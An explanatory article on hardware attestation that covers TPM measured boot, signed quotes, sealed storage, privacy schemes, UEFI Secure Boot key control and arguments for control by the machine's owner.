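# Hardware attestation: proving what software a computer runs, and who should hold the keys

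## How a computer proves what software it started

Hardware attestation lets a computer show someone else which software it started. A small security chip, or a protected part of the main processor, records the programs that run during startup. It then signs a report of that record with a key that ordinary software cannot read. Employers, banks, cloud customers and film distributors can use these reports, and researchers have more recently proposed using them to check what AI chips are doing.

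A company whose staff work from home is a typical user of attestation. An employee enters the right password on a laptop and requests confidential files from the company's server. The password identifies the employee but not the software on the laptop. Someone may have replaced the operating system with an altered copy that looks the same but forwards every file to a stranger. The company wants to detect this before it releases any files.

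Asking the operating system what software started does not help, because whoever altered it can also make it give the answer the original would have given. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Giving the operating system a secret key to sign its answers does not help much either. *Lecture Notes on Trusted Computing* (Fredrikson) points out that operating systems are large and full of bugs, and attackers break into them routinely, so the key would leak. The key has to be kept where the operating system cannot reach it, and the record of what started has to begin before the operating system runs.

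The machine's owner sometimes does the checking and is sometimes the one being checked. In the laptop case, the company owns the machine and does the checking. Weinhold's lecture *Trusted Computing* describes a seller of digital content that wants only approved software on the customer's computer to be able to use that content, so the owner is the person under suspicion. The lecture also describes a customer who rents a server and does not trust the firm that runs it, and a remote operator of an industrial plant who does not trust the local technicians. All these cases use the same mechanism, but they differ in who checks whom and who holds the keys.

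### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called its hash or digest. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, or work back from a hash to a file that produces it, so the hash identifies the file. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software, taken before that software runs.

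A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key made the signature and that the message has not changed since.

A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, for example a chip maker's statement that a certain key belongs to one of its chips. Someone who trusts the chip maker and has its public key can accept the chip's key without having seen that chip before.

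### Measured boot

On most PCs, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps the record. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the standard for it, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, which reached Version 185 in March 2026. A TPM contains a random number generator, a key generator, a little permanent storage and eight to twenty-four registers for measurements. It may be a separate chip or a firmware component. Intel's *Trusted Platform Modules and Measured Boot* (2025) also describes a virtual TPM, which virtualization software provides to each virtual machine.

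A TPM has no view of the rest of the machine. It only responds to commands, so software on the main processor has to take the measurements and send them in. Measured boot arranges the start-up so that each stage measures the next one before handing over control. The University of Wisconsin's *Trustworthy Computing* gives the sequence for a PC, roughly as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs the boot block, a small part of the firmware (the software built into the machine). The boot block has the TPM set its registers to zero.
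2. The boot block hashes the rest of the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and then runs the firmware.
3. The firmware hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system from the disk, sends the hash to the TPM and runs the bootloader.
4. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The proof depends on measuring each piece of software before it runs. An altered bootloader can do anything once it has control, but by then the firmware has already sent the bootloader's hash to the TPM, and no command can remove it. The command that sets the registers to zero works only once after each power-up, so malicious software would have to restart the machine to clear them, and the boot block would run first again.

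Software also cannot write a chosen value into a register, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only extend the register. The TPM takes the old value, attaches the new measurement to the end of it, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. A register stays the same size even after taking in thousands of measurements, and its final value depends on each one and on their order.

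A toy version with small numbers makes this easier to follow. Replace the hash function with the rule

new = (10 × old + m) mod 97

where m is the measurement and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0. Say that the firmware has the measurement 12, the bootloader 35 and the kernel 7. After the firmware the register holds 12. The bootloader gives 10 × 12 + 35 = 155, which leaves 58. The kernel gives 10 × 58 + 7 = 587, which leaves 5. Someone who expects this exact system will look for a 5.

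| What happened | Measurements | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected system | 12, 35, 7 | 12, 58, 5 |
| Altered bootloader | 12, 36, 7 | 12, 59, 15 |
| Last two measurements swapped | 12, 7, 35 | 12, 30, 44 |

Unlike a real hash function, the toy rule is easy to run backwards. Suppose an altered bootloader has left the register at 15 and the attacker wants it to read 5. The attacker needs a value m for which 10 × 15 + m leaves 5, and 49 works because 150 + 49 = 199, which leaves 5. One extra extension with the value 49 therefore hides the attack. With a real hash function, the attacker faces the same equation but can't solve it by arithmetic. Fredrikson writes out the equations for a two-step forgery and shows that solving them amounts to finding an input for a given hash, which a cryptographic hash function makes infeasible.

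The older TPM 1.2 uses only the SHA-1 hash function, and researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker who did this with a piece of boot software could swap one version for the other without changing the register's value. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore recommend TPM 2.0, which can use SHA-256, a hash function that has so far resisted such attacks.

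Real machines spread their measurements over several registers, so that an update to one class of software doesn't change the values for the others. On a PC, the even-numbered registers mostly cover code and the odd-numbered ones the settings that go with it. Registers 0 and 1 are for the firmware, 2 and 3 for add-in cards, and 4 and 5 for the bootloader. The bootloader puts its own measurements in 8 and 9, and the operating system can add more in 10.

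The chain starts with the boot block, which nothing measures before it runs, so a remote party has to assume that the first measurement is correct. If someone has tampered with the code that makes it, that code can send the TPM the hash of the proper firmware and then run something else, which makes every later measurement worthless. Fedorkow and colleagues stress that the TPM and its supplier cannot assure that the first measurement is correct. That protection has to come from elsewhere, such as firmware that nobody can rewrite or that accepts only signed updates.

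Some processors can start measuring software without relying on the firmware, a method the Wisconsin slides call "late launch". A special instruction (SENTER on Intel processors, SKINIT on AMD's) puts the processor into a clean state, sets register 17 to zero, measures a small loader into that register and jumps to it. This works even if the machine's earlier start-up may have gone wrong. The remote party still has to trust the first step, but the processor now performs that step instead of the firmware.

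### Measured boot reports and verified boot refuses

Measured boot does not stop any software from running. In the example above, the altered bootloader and then the kernel still ran, and the TPM's register held 15 instead of 5. Measured boot does nothing further unless someone asks for the register's value.

Verified boot is a different design, in which the machine holds an approved hash or a public key, checks each stage against it, and halts if the hash differs or the signature fails. Weinhold gives verified boot the motto "There can be only one OS" and the design that reports what started the motto "Choose your OS". On PCs, verified boot usually takes the form of UEFI Secure Boot, which has its own hierarchy of keys.

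Many machines use both verified boot and measured boot. On a PC, register 7 records the keys and settings that verified boot used, so a remote party who sees that register can tell whether someone has switched verified boot off or added a key.

Measured boot seems the less restrictive of the two for the owner, who can start any system. Other people learn about it only if the machine sends them a report. In practice, the owner's freedom depends on how many services ask for reports and what they accept. If a bank requires the report and rejects every machine whose values are not on its list, an owner who wants to use the bank must run listed software, even though the machine can start other software.

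### The attestation exchange

In remote attestation, a computer sends a signed report of the software it started to another party, called the verifier. The verifier checks the report and decides whether the software is acceptable. Fedorkow and colleagues describe this exchange for routers and switches, and laptops and servers follow the same pattern.

The verifier generates a random number, the nonce, and sends it to the machine with a list of the registers to report. Software on the machine passes the request to the TPM. The TPM reads the registers, puts their values and the nonce into one data structure and signs it, all inside the chip. The signed structure is called a quote. The machine sends back the quote with its event log, a file that lists, in order, each measurement and what was measured.

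The nonce prevents replay. Without it, malware could save a quote from when the machine was healthy and present it at every later request. With a new nonce each time, an old quote contains the wrong number and the verifier rejects it.

The event log is an ordinary, unsigned file that malware can edit. To check it, the verifier starts from zero, extends with each entry in turn, and compares the result with the signed register. In the toy machine with the altered bootloader, the TPM has signed the value 15. If the log lists 12, 36 and 7, the replay gives 15, so the log is accurate. The verifier then finds that 36 is not among the bootloaders it accepts. If malware has changed the 36 in the log to 35, the replay gives 5 instead of 15, and the verifier rejects the machine without having to know what really ran.

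The log is often unnecessary for the early stages of start-up. These stages run in a fixed order, so a vendor can publish the value that a register should hold, and the verifier compares it with the actual value. But an operating system loads programs in an order that varies from day to day. Because the order affects the result, its register may have no single correct value, and the verifier has to check each log entry.

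The verifier checks the entries against reference values, which are the hashes of software it will accept. The device's maker usually supplies and signs them, but the owner may also produce a list from a machine known to be in good order. Someone also has to decide what counts as a problem. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of start-up from a removable drive, which leaves a trace in a register. The TPM provides the same evidence to administrators who treat this as a security violation and to those who treat it as an authorised way to repair a machine.

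The verifier and the party that acts on the result can be separate organisations. Intel, for example, runs a service called Trust Authority that checks quotes for others. Current standards work has to settle who handles the nonce in such arrangements. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, describes two options. The relying party can create the nonce and pass it to the verifier, or the verifier can return the nonce from the evidence for the relying party to check.

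### How the verifier recognises a genuine TPM

Any program can generate a key pair and sign made-up register values, so the verifier needs evidence that the signing key is inside a real TPM. This evidence starts at the factory, where the TPM gets an endorsement key that identifies that one chip. The private half stays inside the chip, and the chip maker issues a certificate for the public half. According to tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods*, the certificate lists the TPM's manufacturer, model and version, and software can read the certificate from the TPM's storage or download it from a website.

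A different key, the attestation key, signs the quotes, because a general-purpose signing key signs whatever software submits to it. Malware could submit a data structure that looks just like a quote but contains false values. A TPM can mark an attestation key as restricted, so that it signs real quotes but not forged ones.

The verifier must now establish that the endorsement key and the attestation key are in the same TPM. Usually, a certifying body first checks the endorsement certificate to confirm that the TPM is genuine. It then encrypts a secret to the endorsement key so that the TPM will release the secret only if it also holds the attestation key. If the machine returns the secret, it has shown that one TPM holds both keys, and the body issues a certificate for the attestation key. The Trusted Computing Group's specification, *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), calls this mechanism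 "credential protection". A manufacturer can also install an attestation key and its certificate before the machine leaves the factory, so the buyer can skip this procedure.

Even a genuine quote may come from the wrong machine. A compromised router could pass the verifier's challenge to a healthy router and return the healthy one's quote as its own. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this with a second certificate, which identifies the device at the other end of the network connection. Both certificates carry the same serial number and manufacturer's signature, so the verifier can confirm that the quote and the connection belong to one device.

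Verifiers trust every TPM from the same maker equally, which is a weakness. Fredrikson notes that if the secret key of even one TPM leaks, an attacker can put it into a software imitation of a TPM and sign any register values, with a certificate that looks valid. Verifiers then depend on somebody noticing the leak and revoking the certificate.

### Sealed storage

The registers can also protect data on the machine without a remote verifier. In a process called sealing, software gives the TPM a piece of data and a set of expected register values, and the TPM encrypts them together under a key that does not leave the chip. The encrypted result can be stored on an ordinary disk. When software later asks for the data, the TPM decrypts the package and releases the data only if the expected values match the current ones. The early TPM command that Fredrikson describes accepts at most 256 bytes,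 so programs normally seal an encryption key and use that key to encrypt everything else.

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, seals the key that unlocks the disk to registers that cover the firmware, the boot record and Windows's own boot manager. A thief who starts the laptop from a different operating system gets different register values, so the TPM does not release the key. The owner can also require a PIN.

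The TPM cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary repair. A firmware update changes the firmware's hash, so whoever installs it must first reseal the data to the values the new version will produce. Moving the disk to another computer or replacing the main board locks the owner out. BitLocker therefore lets people keep a recovery key on paper or a USB stick.

Software can also seal data to a system other than the one running. In Weinhold's example, Windows seals a secret to the hash of another operating system, PlayOS, and leaves the sealed package on the disk. The TPM compares that hash with the running system's and releases the secret only if they match, so neither Windows nor a third operating system can retrieve it. This is useful for preparing an update, but it also lets a film seller tie a decryption key to an approved video player, so that customers can't read the key even though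 they own the computer, the disk and the TPM.

### Privacy

A certified endorsement key amounts to a permanent serial number. If a laptop showed it to every service that asked for a report, those services could compare their records and track the laptop across them. This matters a good deal for personal computers but hardly at all for routers. Fedorkow and colleagues put the router's serial number in its certificates so that network operators can keep track of their equipment.

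The contents of a report can also be sensitive. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* warns that the evidence reveals a lot about a device and possibly about the people who use it. An attacker who learns that a machine runs a vulnerable version of its firmware can target that vulnerability.

One standard way to avoid revealing a chip's permanent identity to every service is to use a certifying third party, often called a Privacy CA (certification authority). The machine sends its endorsement certificate only to this authority, which checks it and issues a certificate for an attestation key. The new certificate does not identify the chip. A machine can use a separate attestation key for each service, so two services that compare records find no key in common. The drawback is that the authority sees which chip is behind every attestation key. Users have to trust it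 not to keep a record of this, or at least not to share it.

Direct anonymous attestation, the other standard answer, avoids the list. Birkholz, Newton, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, fit it into the IETF's scheme by adding one role, the DAA Issuer. The issuer checks that a chip is genuine and gives it a credential. The chip can then make signatures that prove it holds a credential from this issuer without showing which one. A verifier learns nothing about the machine's identity except that it is one of a large set of genuine machines. Even with the verifier's help, the issuer cannot trace a signature back to the chip.

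Anonymity makes stolen keys harder to deal with, because a verifier cannot check a chip against a list of revoked certificates when the signature does not identify the chip. The verifier can test a signature against private keys that have become public, but this does not detect a thief who keeps the key secret. Hiding the chip's identity also does not hide the measurements, so a machine with a rare combination of software may still be recognizable.

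### What a valid report leaves open

Suppose the company's server sends the laptop a challenge and finds that the signature is valid, the nonce is correct, the log matches the registers and every log entry is on the list. The company then has strong evidence of which software the laptop loaded, provided that the first measurement was accurate and nobody has extracted the key from its chip.

A matching hash does not show that the software is good, because a hash depends only on a program's bytes and carries no information about what the program does. Fredrikson gives the example of a vulnerable bootloader from a trusted supplier. Every machine that runs it will pass the check, including those that an attacker has since subverted. Similarly, if an insider adds malicious code to a product before the supplier computes the reference hashes, the malicious version becomes the approved one. Fedorkow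 and colleagues consider such attacks particularly hard to detect.

A report also describes software as it was when it loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug in a running program an hour later, the program in memory changes but the registers don't. The University of Wisconsin slides give the example of the computer game Quake, where a server may accept a player because the game's code is unmodified, and the player may then break into the running game through a flaw in that code. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture keeps measuring programs as they start, long after boot. This adds more software to the record, but each entry still describes a program as it was before it ran. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of programs in memory out of their design and describe it as a problem many researchers are working on.

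The machine may also have restarted since it sent the report. In Weinhold's example, a computer starts Linux, answers the verifier's challenge correctly and then reboots into Windows. The verifier still has a valid report for Linux, so it sends data meant for Linux, and Windows receives it. Creating new key pairs at every boot solves this problem. The TPM certifies the new public keys together with the hash of the running system, and the verifier encrypts its data to one of them. The matching private key exists only in memory and disappears when the machine restarts, so Windows cannot decrypt the data.

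TPM 2.0 also keeps a count of resets, so a verifier can request a second quote and compare the counts to see whether the machine has restarted in between. But the second quote can also go out of date, because a machine's state can always change immediately after it produces its evidence. The IETF architecture acknowledges this and leaves each verifier to decide how old a report it will accept.

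## The different keys and who holds them today

When the company in the laptop example checked a report, it relied on a key inside the TPM, a certificate from the TPM's maker and its own list of acceptable software. Before that, the laptop had started only software whose signatures it could verify with keys that the PC maker and Microsoft had installed. The company, the TPM maker, the PC maker and Microsoft therefore each had a different power over the laptop.

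Five kinds of key matter here. Boot-verification keys determine which software can start. An endorsement key identifies one security chip, and an attestation key signs that chip's reports. A firmware-signing key authorises the built-in software of a machine or a chip inside it. A licence key belongs to an outside body whose signature a chip needs to keep working.

Each of these keys is a pair, with a public half and a private half. A PC stores only the public half of a boot-verification key. Whoever created the key keeps the private half, which can approve new software. The private half of an attestation key is in the PC itself, inside a chip that does not reveal it, so an owner can physically possess the key without controlling what it signs.

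### Boot-verification keys on a PC

UEFI is the standard for the firmware of modern PCs, and UEFI Secure Boot is its version of verified boot. The firmware stores a list of allowed software, a list of forbidden software and two levels of keys that protect the lists. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the normal arrangement:

| Item | What it is for | Who normally supplies it | Whose signature can change it |
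|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes of software that may start | Microsoft and the PC maker, sometimes other software vendors | Holder of a key-exchange key or the platform key |
| Forbidden list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of software that may not start | Mostly Microsoft | Holder of a key-exchange key or the platform key |
| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | Approving changes to the two lists | Microsoft and the PC maker | Holder of the platform key |
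| Platform key (PK) | Approving changes to the key-exchange keys | PC maker | Holder of the current platform key |

The firmware first compares each piece of boot software with the forbidden list and blocks anything that matches. It then runs software that matches the allowed list and blocks everything else. The platform key and the key-exchange keys only control who can edit the lists.

Blocking one piece of software does not always stop the machine from starting. In an example from the NSA, a PC with a blocked disk controller can still start from a disk on another controller. The firmware's own checks end at the bootloader, which then has to check the kernel.

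The PC maker sets all this up in the factory. According to Microsoft, the maker stores the lists and the key-exchange keys, tests the firmware, locks it against editing and then generates the platform key. Microsoft says the maker or a delegate keeps the private half. One platform key may serve a single machine, a whole model or everything the maker sells. Whoever has the private half controls the Secure Boot policy of every machine with the matching public half, so a leak affects all of them.

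There are two ways to change the keys and lists after a computer leaves the factory. One is a signed update. Hansen Partnership's *The Meaning of all the UEFI Keys* explains that the firmware accepts an update only if its digital signature proves that the sender has the right private key. The other is physical presence, where someone at the machine makes the change in the firmware's setup menu.

The PC maker can use signed updates to change everything in the table. Microsoft cannot replace the platform key or the key-exchange keys, but its own key-exchange key lets it edit the lists of allowed and forbidden software. It can therefore allow a new operating system to start on a PC it does not own, or block one that used to start.

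The owner has neither private key, so what the owner can change depends on the setup menu. On a PC with what Microsoft calls Custom Mode, the owner can delete the maker's platform key, which turns Secure Boot off. The owner can then install a new platform key, choose the key-exchange keys and lists, and turn Secure Boot back on. If the owner leaves out the old key-exchange keys, the PC maker and Microsoft can no longer sign changes to the lists. The owner then has to keep the forbidden list up to date, and the NSA warns that a customised setup can be hard to configure and maintain.

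A computer's user may not be its owner. Microsoft's *UEFI requirements for Windows editions on SoC platforms* lets makers protect the setup menu with an administrator password or a smart card. If an employer sets such a password on its laptops, the employees who use them cannot change the keys.

### Microsoft as the common signer

Microsoft has supplied the same three certificates to PC makers since Windows 8, according to its notes on their expiry. One is for its key-exchange key, one for the key that signs the Windows bootloader and one for the key that signs other companies' boot software. A set from 2023 is replacing them as they expire during 2026.

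The 2023 set splits the third-party certificate in two (Microsoft, 2025). One certificate covers bootloaders, and the other covers option ROMs, the firmware on add-in cards. An owner who needs a graphics card's firmware to run can now accept it without also accepting every third-party bootloader Microsoft has signed.

A Linux distribution that wanted its own certificate on every PC's allowed list would have to persuade each PC maker to add it. A signature from Microsoft already works on most PCs on sale, so Microsoft is the common signer for much of the industry, including operating systems that compete with Windows.

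Microsoft reserves the right to refuse to sign any submission, according to *UPDATED: UEFI Signing Requirements* (Kevin Tremblay, Microsoft, 2021). Microsoft turns down test versions, code with known vulnerabilities, and products that only one organisation will use. For internal software, it advises organisations to add their own key to the allowed list or to turn Secure Boot off during development.

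Microsoft also refuses to sign code under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), a free-software licence. The concern is that such a licence might entitle a customer to demand the keys needed to install a modified version. Tremblay gives the example of GRUB 2, the bootloader that most Linux distributions use. Revised requirements took effect on 20 October 2025. According to Microsoft's summary of the changes, they keep the GPLv3 exclusion and add an annual independent security audit.

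Some new PCs do not accept Microsoft's third-party signature. According to a question on the page of a Microsoft online event, *Post-expiration behavior for 3rd Party / Option ROM CAs*, the setting for this certificate is off by default on many "Secured-core" PCs, a class of business machines with extra protections. The owner has to turn it on before an ordinary Linux installer will start.

### Shim and the owner's own keys

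Linux distributions get around the licence problem with shim, a small bootloader whose only job is to check and start another one. Microsoft signs shim, and the copy it signs contains the distribution's own certificate. The distribution can then sign its later boot software itself. A typical start goes like this:

1. The firmware finds that Microsoft's signature on shim matches a certificate on the allowed list, and runs shim.
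2. Shim checks GRUB against the distribution's certificate and runs it.
3. GRUB has shim check the kernel's signature in the same way, and then starts the kernel.
4. The kernel may go on to check the signatures of drivers and other modules that it loads.

Shim also keeps a list of Machine Owner Keys (MOKs) and a matching list of forbidden keys. An owner who has compiled a modified kernel can create a key pair, submit the public key to shim, restart the machine and confirm the addition on a screen that appears before Linux starts. The owner can then sign the kernel with the private key, and shim will accept it without any involvement from Microsoft or the PC maker.

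This gives the owner control over the kernel, but it still depends on Microsoft's signature. If Microsoft adds that copy of shim to the forbidden list, the firmware will not run it, and the owner's keys inside it become useless. NSA notes that, for this reason, owners rarely remove Microsoft's third-party certificate, although some Linux users remove the one for Windows.

Microsoft also sets conditions on keys it does not hold. Before Microsoft signs a copy of shim, a review board checks how the distribution protects its own signing keys. The 2022 version of the rules required the distribution to keep its keys in cryptographic hardware, limit their use to trusted staff and have a way to revoke everything that shim loads. If a distribution loses or misuses a key, Microsoft revokes the submissions that rely on it, and the distribution's users may be unable to start their machines until they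 install a new version.

### What Microsoft required of PC makers

Owners have access to the setup menu partly because of Microsoft's certification rules. A PC maker has to follow these rules to sell a machine as certified for Windows, though they are not law. The rules for Windows 8 treated x86 and Arm processors in opposite ways. Nearly all PCs at the time had x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make, while Arm processors were mostly in phones and tablets.

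The Windows 8.1 edition of Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems* required makers of x86 machines to let a physically present user edit the keys and lists in Custom Mode, and turn Secure Boot off without the private platform key. It did not allow software to turn Secure Boot off, so malware could not use the same option.

On Arm machines, Microsoft prohibited both options. On those with the low-power "connected standby" feature, it also limited the allowed list to the certificate for Windows itself. This excluded the third-party certificate, so even a copy of shim that Microsoft had signed would not start.

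Aaron Williamson of the Software Freedom Law Center criticised the original Windows 8 version of these rules in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices* (2012). He argued that the Arm restrictions had nothing to do with security, because Microsoft would hardly have required Custom Mode on x86 machines if it were dangerous. His explanation was that Microsoft faced two commercial obstacles on PCs that it didn't face on Arm. It had about 90% of the market for PC operating systems, so the same restrictions there could have brought in competition regulators, and it had customers who wanted to install older versions of Windows.

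The difference between the two sets of rules weakens any simple defence of them on security grounds, since an attacker at the keyboard is equally dangerous on either processor. But it does not prove Microsoft's motive. The company may have wanted its tablets to work like others of the time, many of which also ran only their maker's system.

Microsoft later relaxed the ban and weakened the guarantee. Its Windows 10 rules for systems on a chip (chips that combine the processor with other main parts) let the maker decide whether to offer Custom Mode or an off switch. But the rules still allowed only Microsoft's key-exchange key at the factory and no extra signatures on the allowed list.

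The general rules for Windows 10 version 2004 contained a similar exception, which Solomon Peachy quoted on a Fedora Linux mailing list in July 2020. It let manufacturers leave both options out of devices "designed to always boot with a specific secure boot configuration". Peachy pointed out that the rules did not define such devices, and he thought the exception applied only to Arm machines. The person he was answering had heard second-hand of recent laptops from large vendors that lacked both options, but named no models.

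Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Compatibility Program Specifications and Policies* now offers specifications for Windows 11 versions 25H2 and 26H1. The wording from 2020 does not show what these newer specifications allow. NSA's guidance from December 2025 still describes customisation as something owners can do, so the options remain common in practice. Someone who needs them should check the documentation for the exact model before buying, and should not assume that a Windows logo guarantees them.

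### Endorsement and attestation keys

The security chip generates its own endorsement key pair, as Weinhold describes, and the chip's maker certifies only the public half, so neither the maker nor the owner needs a copy of the private half.

The maker's power comes from the key that signs these certificates. The maker could certify a key that is not in any real chip, and whoever held that key could send false reports that verifiers would believe. The maker could also revoke a real chip's certificate, and services that check for revocation would stop accepting the machine. But the certificate key does not let the maker read the owner's files or block an operating system.

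An owner gains little by replacing the endorsement key. A new key would have no certificate from the chip maker, so outside verifiers would have no reason to believe it was in a genuine TPM. A company that checks only its own machines can record each TPM's public key when it sets up the machine and certify the keys itself.

Attestation keys are easier to replace, because software on the PC can ask the TPM to create one and the owner can delete it. The private half stays in the chip, so the owner can refuse to send a report but cannot change what it contains. This protects a company against malware on its laptops, and also a film seller against the owner of a home PC.

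### Firmware-signing keys

Manufacturers create firmware-signing keys and keep the private halves. The PC maker has one for the machine's firmware, and the makers of the processor, the TPM and other chips have their own for the software inside those parts. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance* (2025) treats creating and storing the platform key and firmware-update keys as the PC maker's job.

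The owner usually cannot replace these keys. A few companies sell PCs with open-source firmware that the owner can rebuild, but the processor still accepts updates to its internal code only from the processor's maker. Microsoft also requires rollback protection, which stops anyone from reinstalling an old firmware version with a known flaw, including an owner who prefers that version for another reason.

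A firmware-signing key gives its holder more power than any of the keys described so far. The machine's firmware takes the first measurements and enforces Secure Boot, and the TPM's internal software protects the endorsement and attestation keys. Someone who can sign new versions of both could make the machine misreport which system it is running.

This power also extends to the boot-verification keys. Microsoft's rules for systems on a chip give two ways to update the signature lists, one of which is a firmware update signed by the PC maker. The Windows 8.1 rules required makers to preserve the owner's Secure Boot settings during normal updates, but this was a condition of certification, and the signature check does not enforce it. An owner who has installed a new platform key still depends on the maker for as long as the machine accepts the maker's firmware.

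### Licence keys

With a licence key, an outside body, which might be the manufacturer or a government agency, creates the key pair and keeps the private half. The chip contains the public half. The chip works for a limited time or a limited amount of computation and then needs a newly signed licence. The design has to prevent the owner from replacing the public half, because the owner could then issue the licences.

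A chip that needs licences stops working if they don't arrive, so the holder of the licence key can stop it by not signing any. A bankruptcy or a broken network connection can have the same effect. By contrast, to block an operating system through Secure Boot, Microsoft has to get an update to the forbidden list onto the machine, and a PC that never receives the update keeps working as before. The boot and attestation systems in ordinary PCs don't require such licences. The idea matters mainly because of proposals to license AI chips.

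### The verifier's list

The verifier controls the list of acceptable measurements, which often matters more to the machine's owner than the keys do. The verifier can change the list at any time without touching the machine, so a customer whose operating system a bank accepts today may be unable to log in tomorrow.

The verifier's list of accepted values can also undercut the owner's freedom to replace the platform key. Register 7 of the TPM covers the Secure Boot keys and lists, so installing a new platform key changes the register's value even if the operating system stays the same. A verifier that accepts only the factory values will then reject the machine.

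### Four devices compared

Phones and data-centre chips have keys for the same purposes, under different names. An iPhone protects its keys with the Secure Enclave, a separate processor on the main chip, and Android phones have similar protected hardware. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI work in data centres can also have a built-in identity key, as Nvidia's H100 does. The table shows who controls each kind of key in normal use. The Android column covers phones whose makers let the owner unlock the bootloader, which allows the phone to run an operating system without an approved signature.

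| | x86 PC | iPhone | Android phone with an unlockable bootloader | Data-centre GPU (Nvidia H100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot-verification keys | PC maker and Microsoft at first; the owner can replace them on most models | Apple; the owner cannot replace them | Phone maker at first; the owner can turn the check off and, on some models, add a key | Nvidia, for the GPU's own firmware |
| Endorsement key, or its equivalent | In the TPM; the TPM maker certifies it | In the Secure Enclave; Apple vouches for it | In protected hardware; Google's certificates vouch for it | In the GPU; Nvidia certifies it |
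| Attestation key | In the TPM; the owner can create more | In the Secure Enclave; Apple certifies it | In protected hardware; certificates lead back to Google | In the GPU; certificates lead back to Nvidia |
| Firmware-signing key | PC maker and chip makers | Apple | Phone maker and chip makers, even after unlocking | Nvidia |
| Licence key | None | None for daily use, but Apple must approve each installation of the system | None | None in general use |
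| Verifier's list (not a key) | Each service that asks for a report | App developers and employers, using Apple's statements | App developers, often using Google's verdict | The customer or a checking service |

The iPhone is the most uniform of the four because Apple controls nearly every row. Its system installations also come closest to a licence. To install or update iOS, the phone requests a signed approval from Apple's server for that particular phone and version. Apple can stop approving an old version, which prevents owners from reinstalling it. Phones already running that version keep working, which would not be true under a licence key.

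Nvidia decides which firmware the GPU will run, but the data centre's operator chooses the server's operating system and the programs that use the GPU. This choice is the owner's main freedom, and the GPU column leaves it out. The firmware signature check does not examine whether those programs train an AI model or forecast the weather.

The Android phone is the clearest case of mixed control. Its owner can unlock the bootloader and install a different operating system without anyone else's signature. But the keys that sign the phone's reports still depend on Google's certificates, and the lower-level firmware still needs its makers' signatures. The protected hardware includes the bootloader's state in its reports, so an app that requests one can detect an unlocked bootloader and refuse to run, and the owner has no key that would make the report read "locked".

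## The case for control by the machine's owner

The owner of an unlocked Android phone chooses its operating system but has no say in what the phone reports about that choice. People who favour owner control want the owner to decide which software may start on a machine and what the machine reports about that software. Many of them accept that security chips are useful. They object to keys that let a software vendor, a film studio or a government overrule the owner.

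In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, asked whose orders a computer should take and warned that media and computer companies were planning to make computers obey them instead of their owners. In *Roots of Trust are difficult* (mjg59, 2023), the developer Matthew Garrett defines "trustworthy" as trusted by the computer's owner. He thinks it is generally a very bad thing to sell devices whose owners cannot decide what to trust.

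### Lockdown and certainty

Cory Doctorow is a novelist who has long campaigned with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. In his 2012 talk *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, he described two ways to build a security chip into a computer. In the first, which he called "lockdown", the machine comes with a set of signing keys and runs only a bootloader that one of those keys has signed, so whoever chose the keys also chooses the operating system. In the second, which he called "certainty", the owner tells the machine which signers to trust, and the machine truthfully reports who signed each bootloader it finds on the disk. The owner decides what to run.

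Doctorow gave the iPhone as an example of lockdown. Android phones of the time let owners run any code but did not check before start-up that the software was what the owner expected, which he described as freedom without certainty. He valued certainty enough to speak in favour of the TPM. The organisers' summary of an earlier version of the talk, *The Coming Century of War Against Your Computer* (2012), records this as a change of mind.

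The talk attributes both designs to the TPM, but this is wrong for lockdown, which is verified boot with the vendor's keys. The machine's firmware does the blocking, while the TPM only records and reports. Norbert Pohlmann's lecture slides on trusted computing list the idea that a TPM measures, monitors or controls anything as a common misconception. A 2007 post on a free-software mailing list, *sad treacherous computing day*, had already pointed out that TPMs come as "empty containers", with no key inside that controls what may boot, and suggested worrying about UEFI instead. Removing the TPM from a locked machine would therefore not unlock it, and a maker can lock a machine that has no TPM.

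Doctorow argued that owners need to know what their computers are running to be secure. Otherwise, they cannot rule out spyware that switches on a microphone or records passwords. Lockdown makes this problem worse when it enforces rules against the owner, as in digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what customers can do with films, music and software they have paid for. DRM needs a program that the owner cannot see or stop, and anyone who hijacks that program can do things to the computer that the owner cannot detect. Doctorow added that governments that rely on such programs tend to make it illegal to explain how they work, so people who find flaws in them keep quiet.

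This argument works well against hidden software but less well against a plain signature check, because Secure Boot with Microsoft's keys hides nothing from the owner and only refuses to start some programs. Doctorow later extended the argument to firmware. *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby*, his January 2024 essay on Pluralistic, cites malware found in UEFI firmware, where the operating system cannot detect or remove it. But a firmware bug can let malware in no matter who holds the boot-verification keys, so the example is a better argument for simpler, more open firmware than for owner-held keys.

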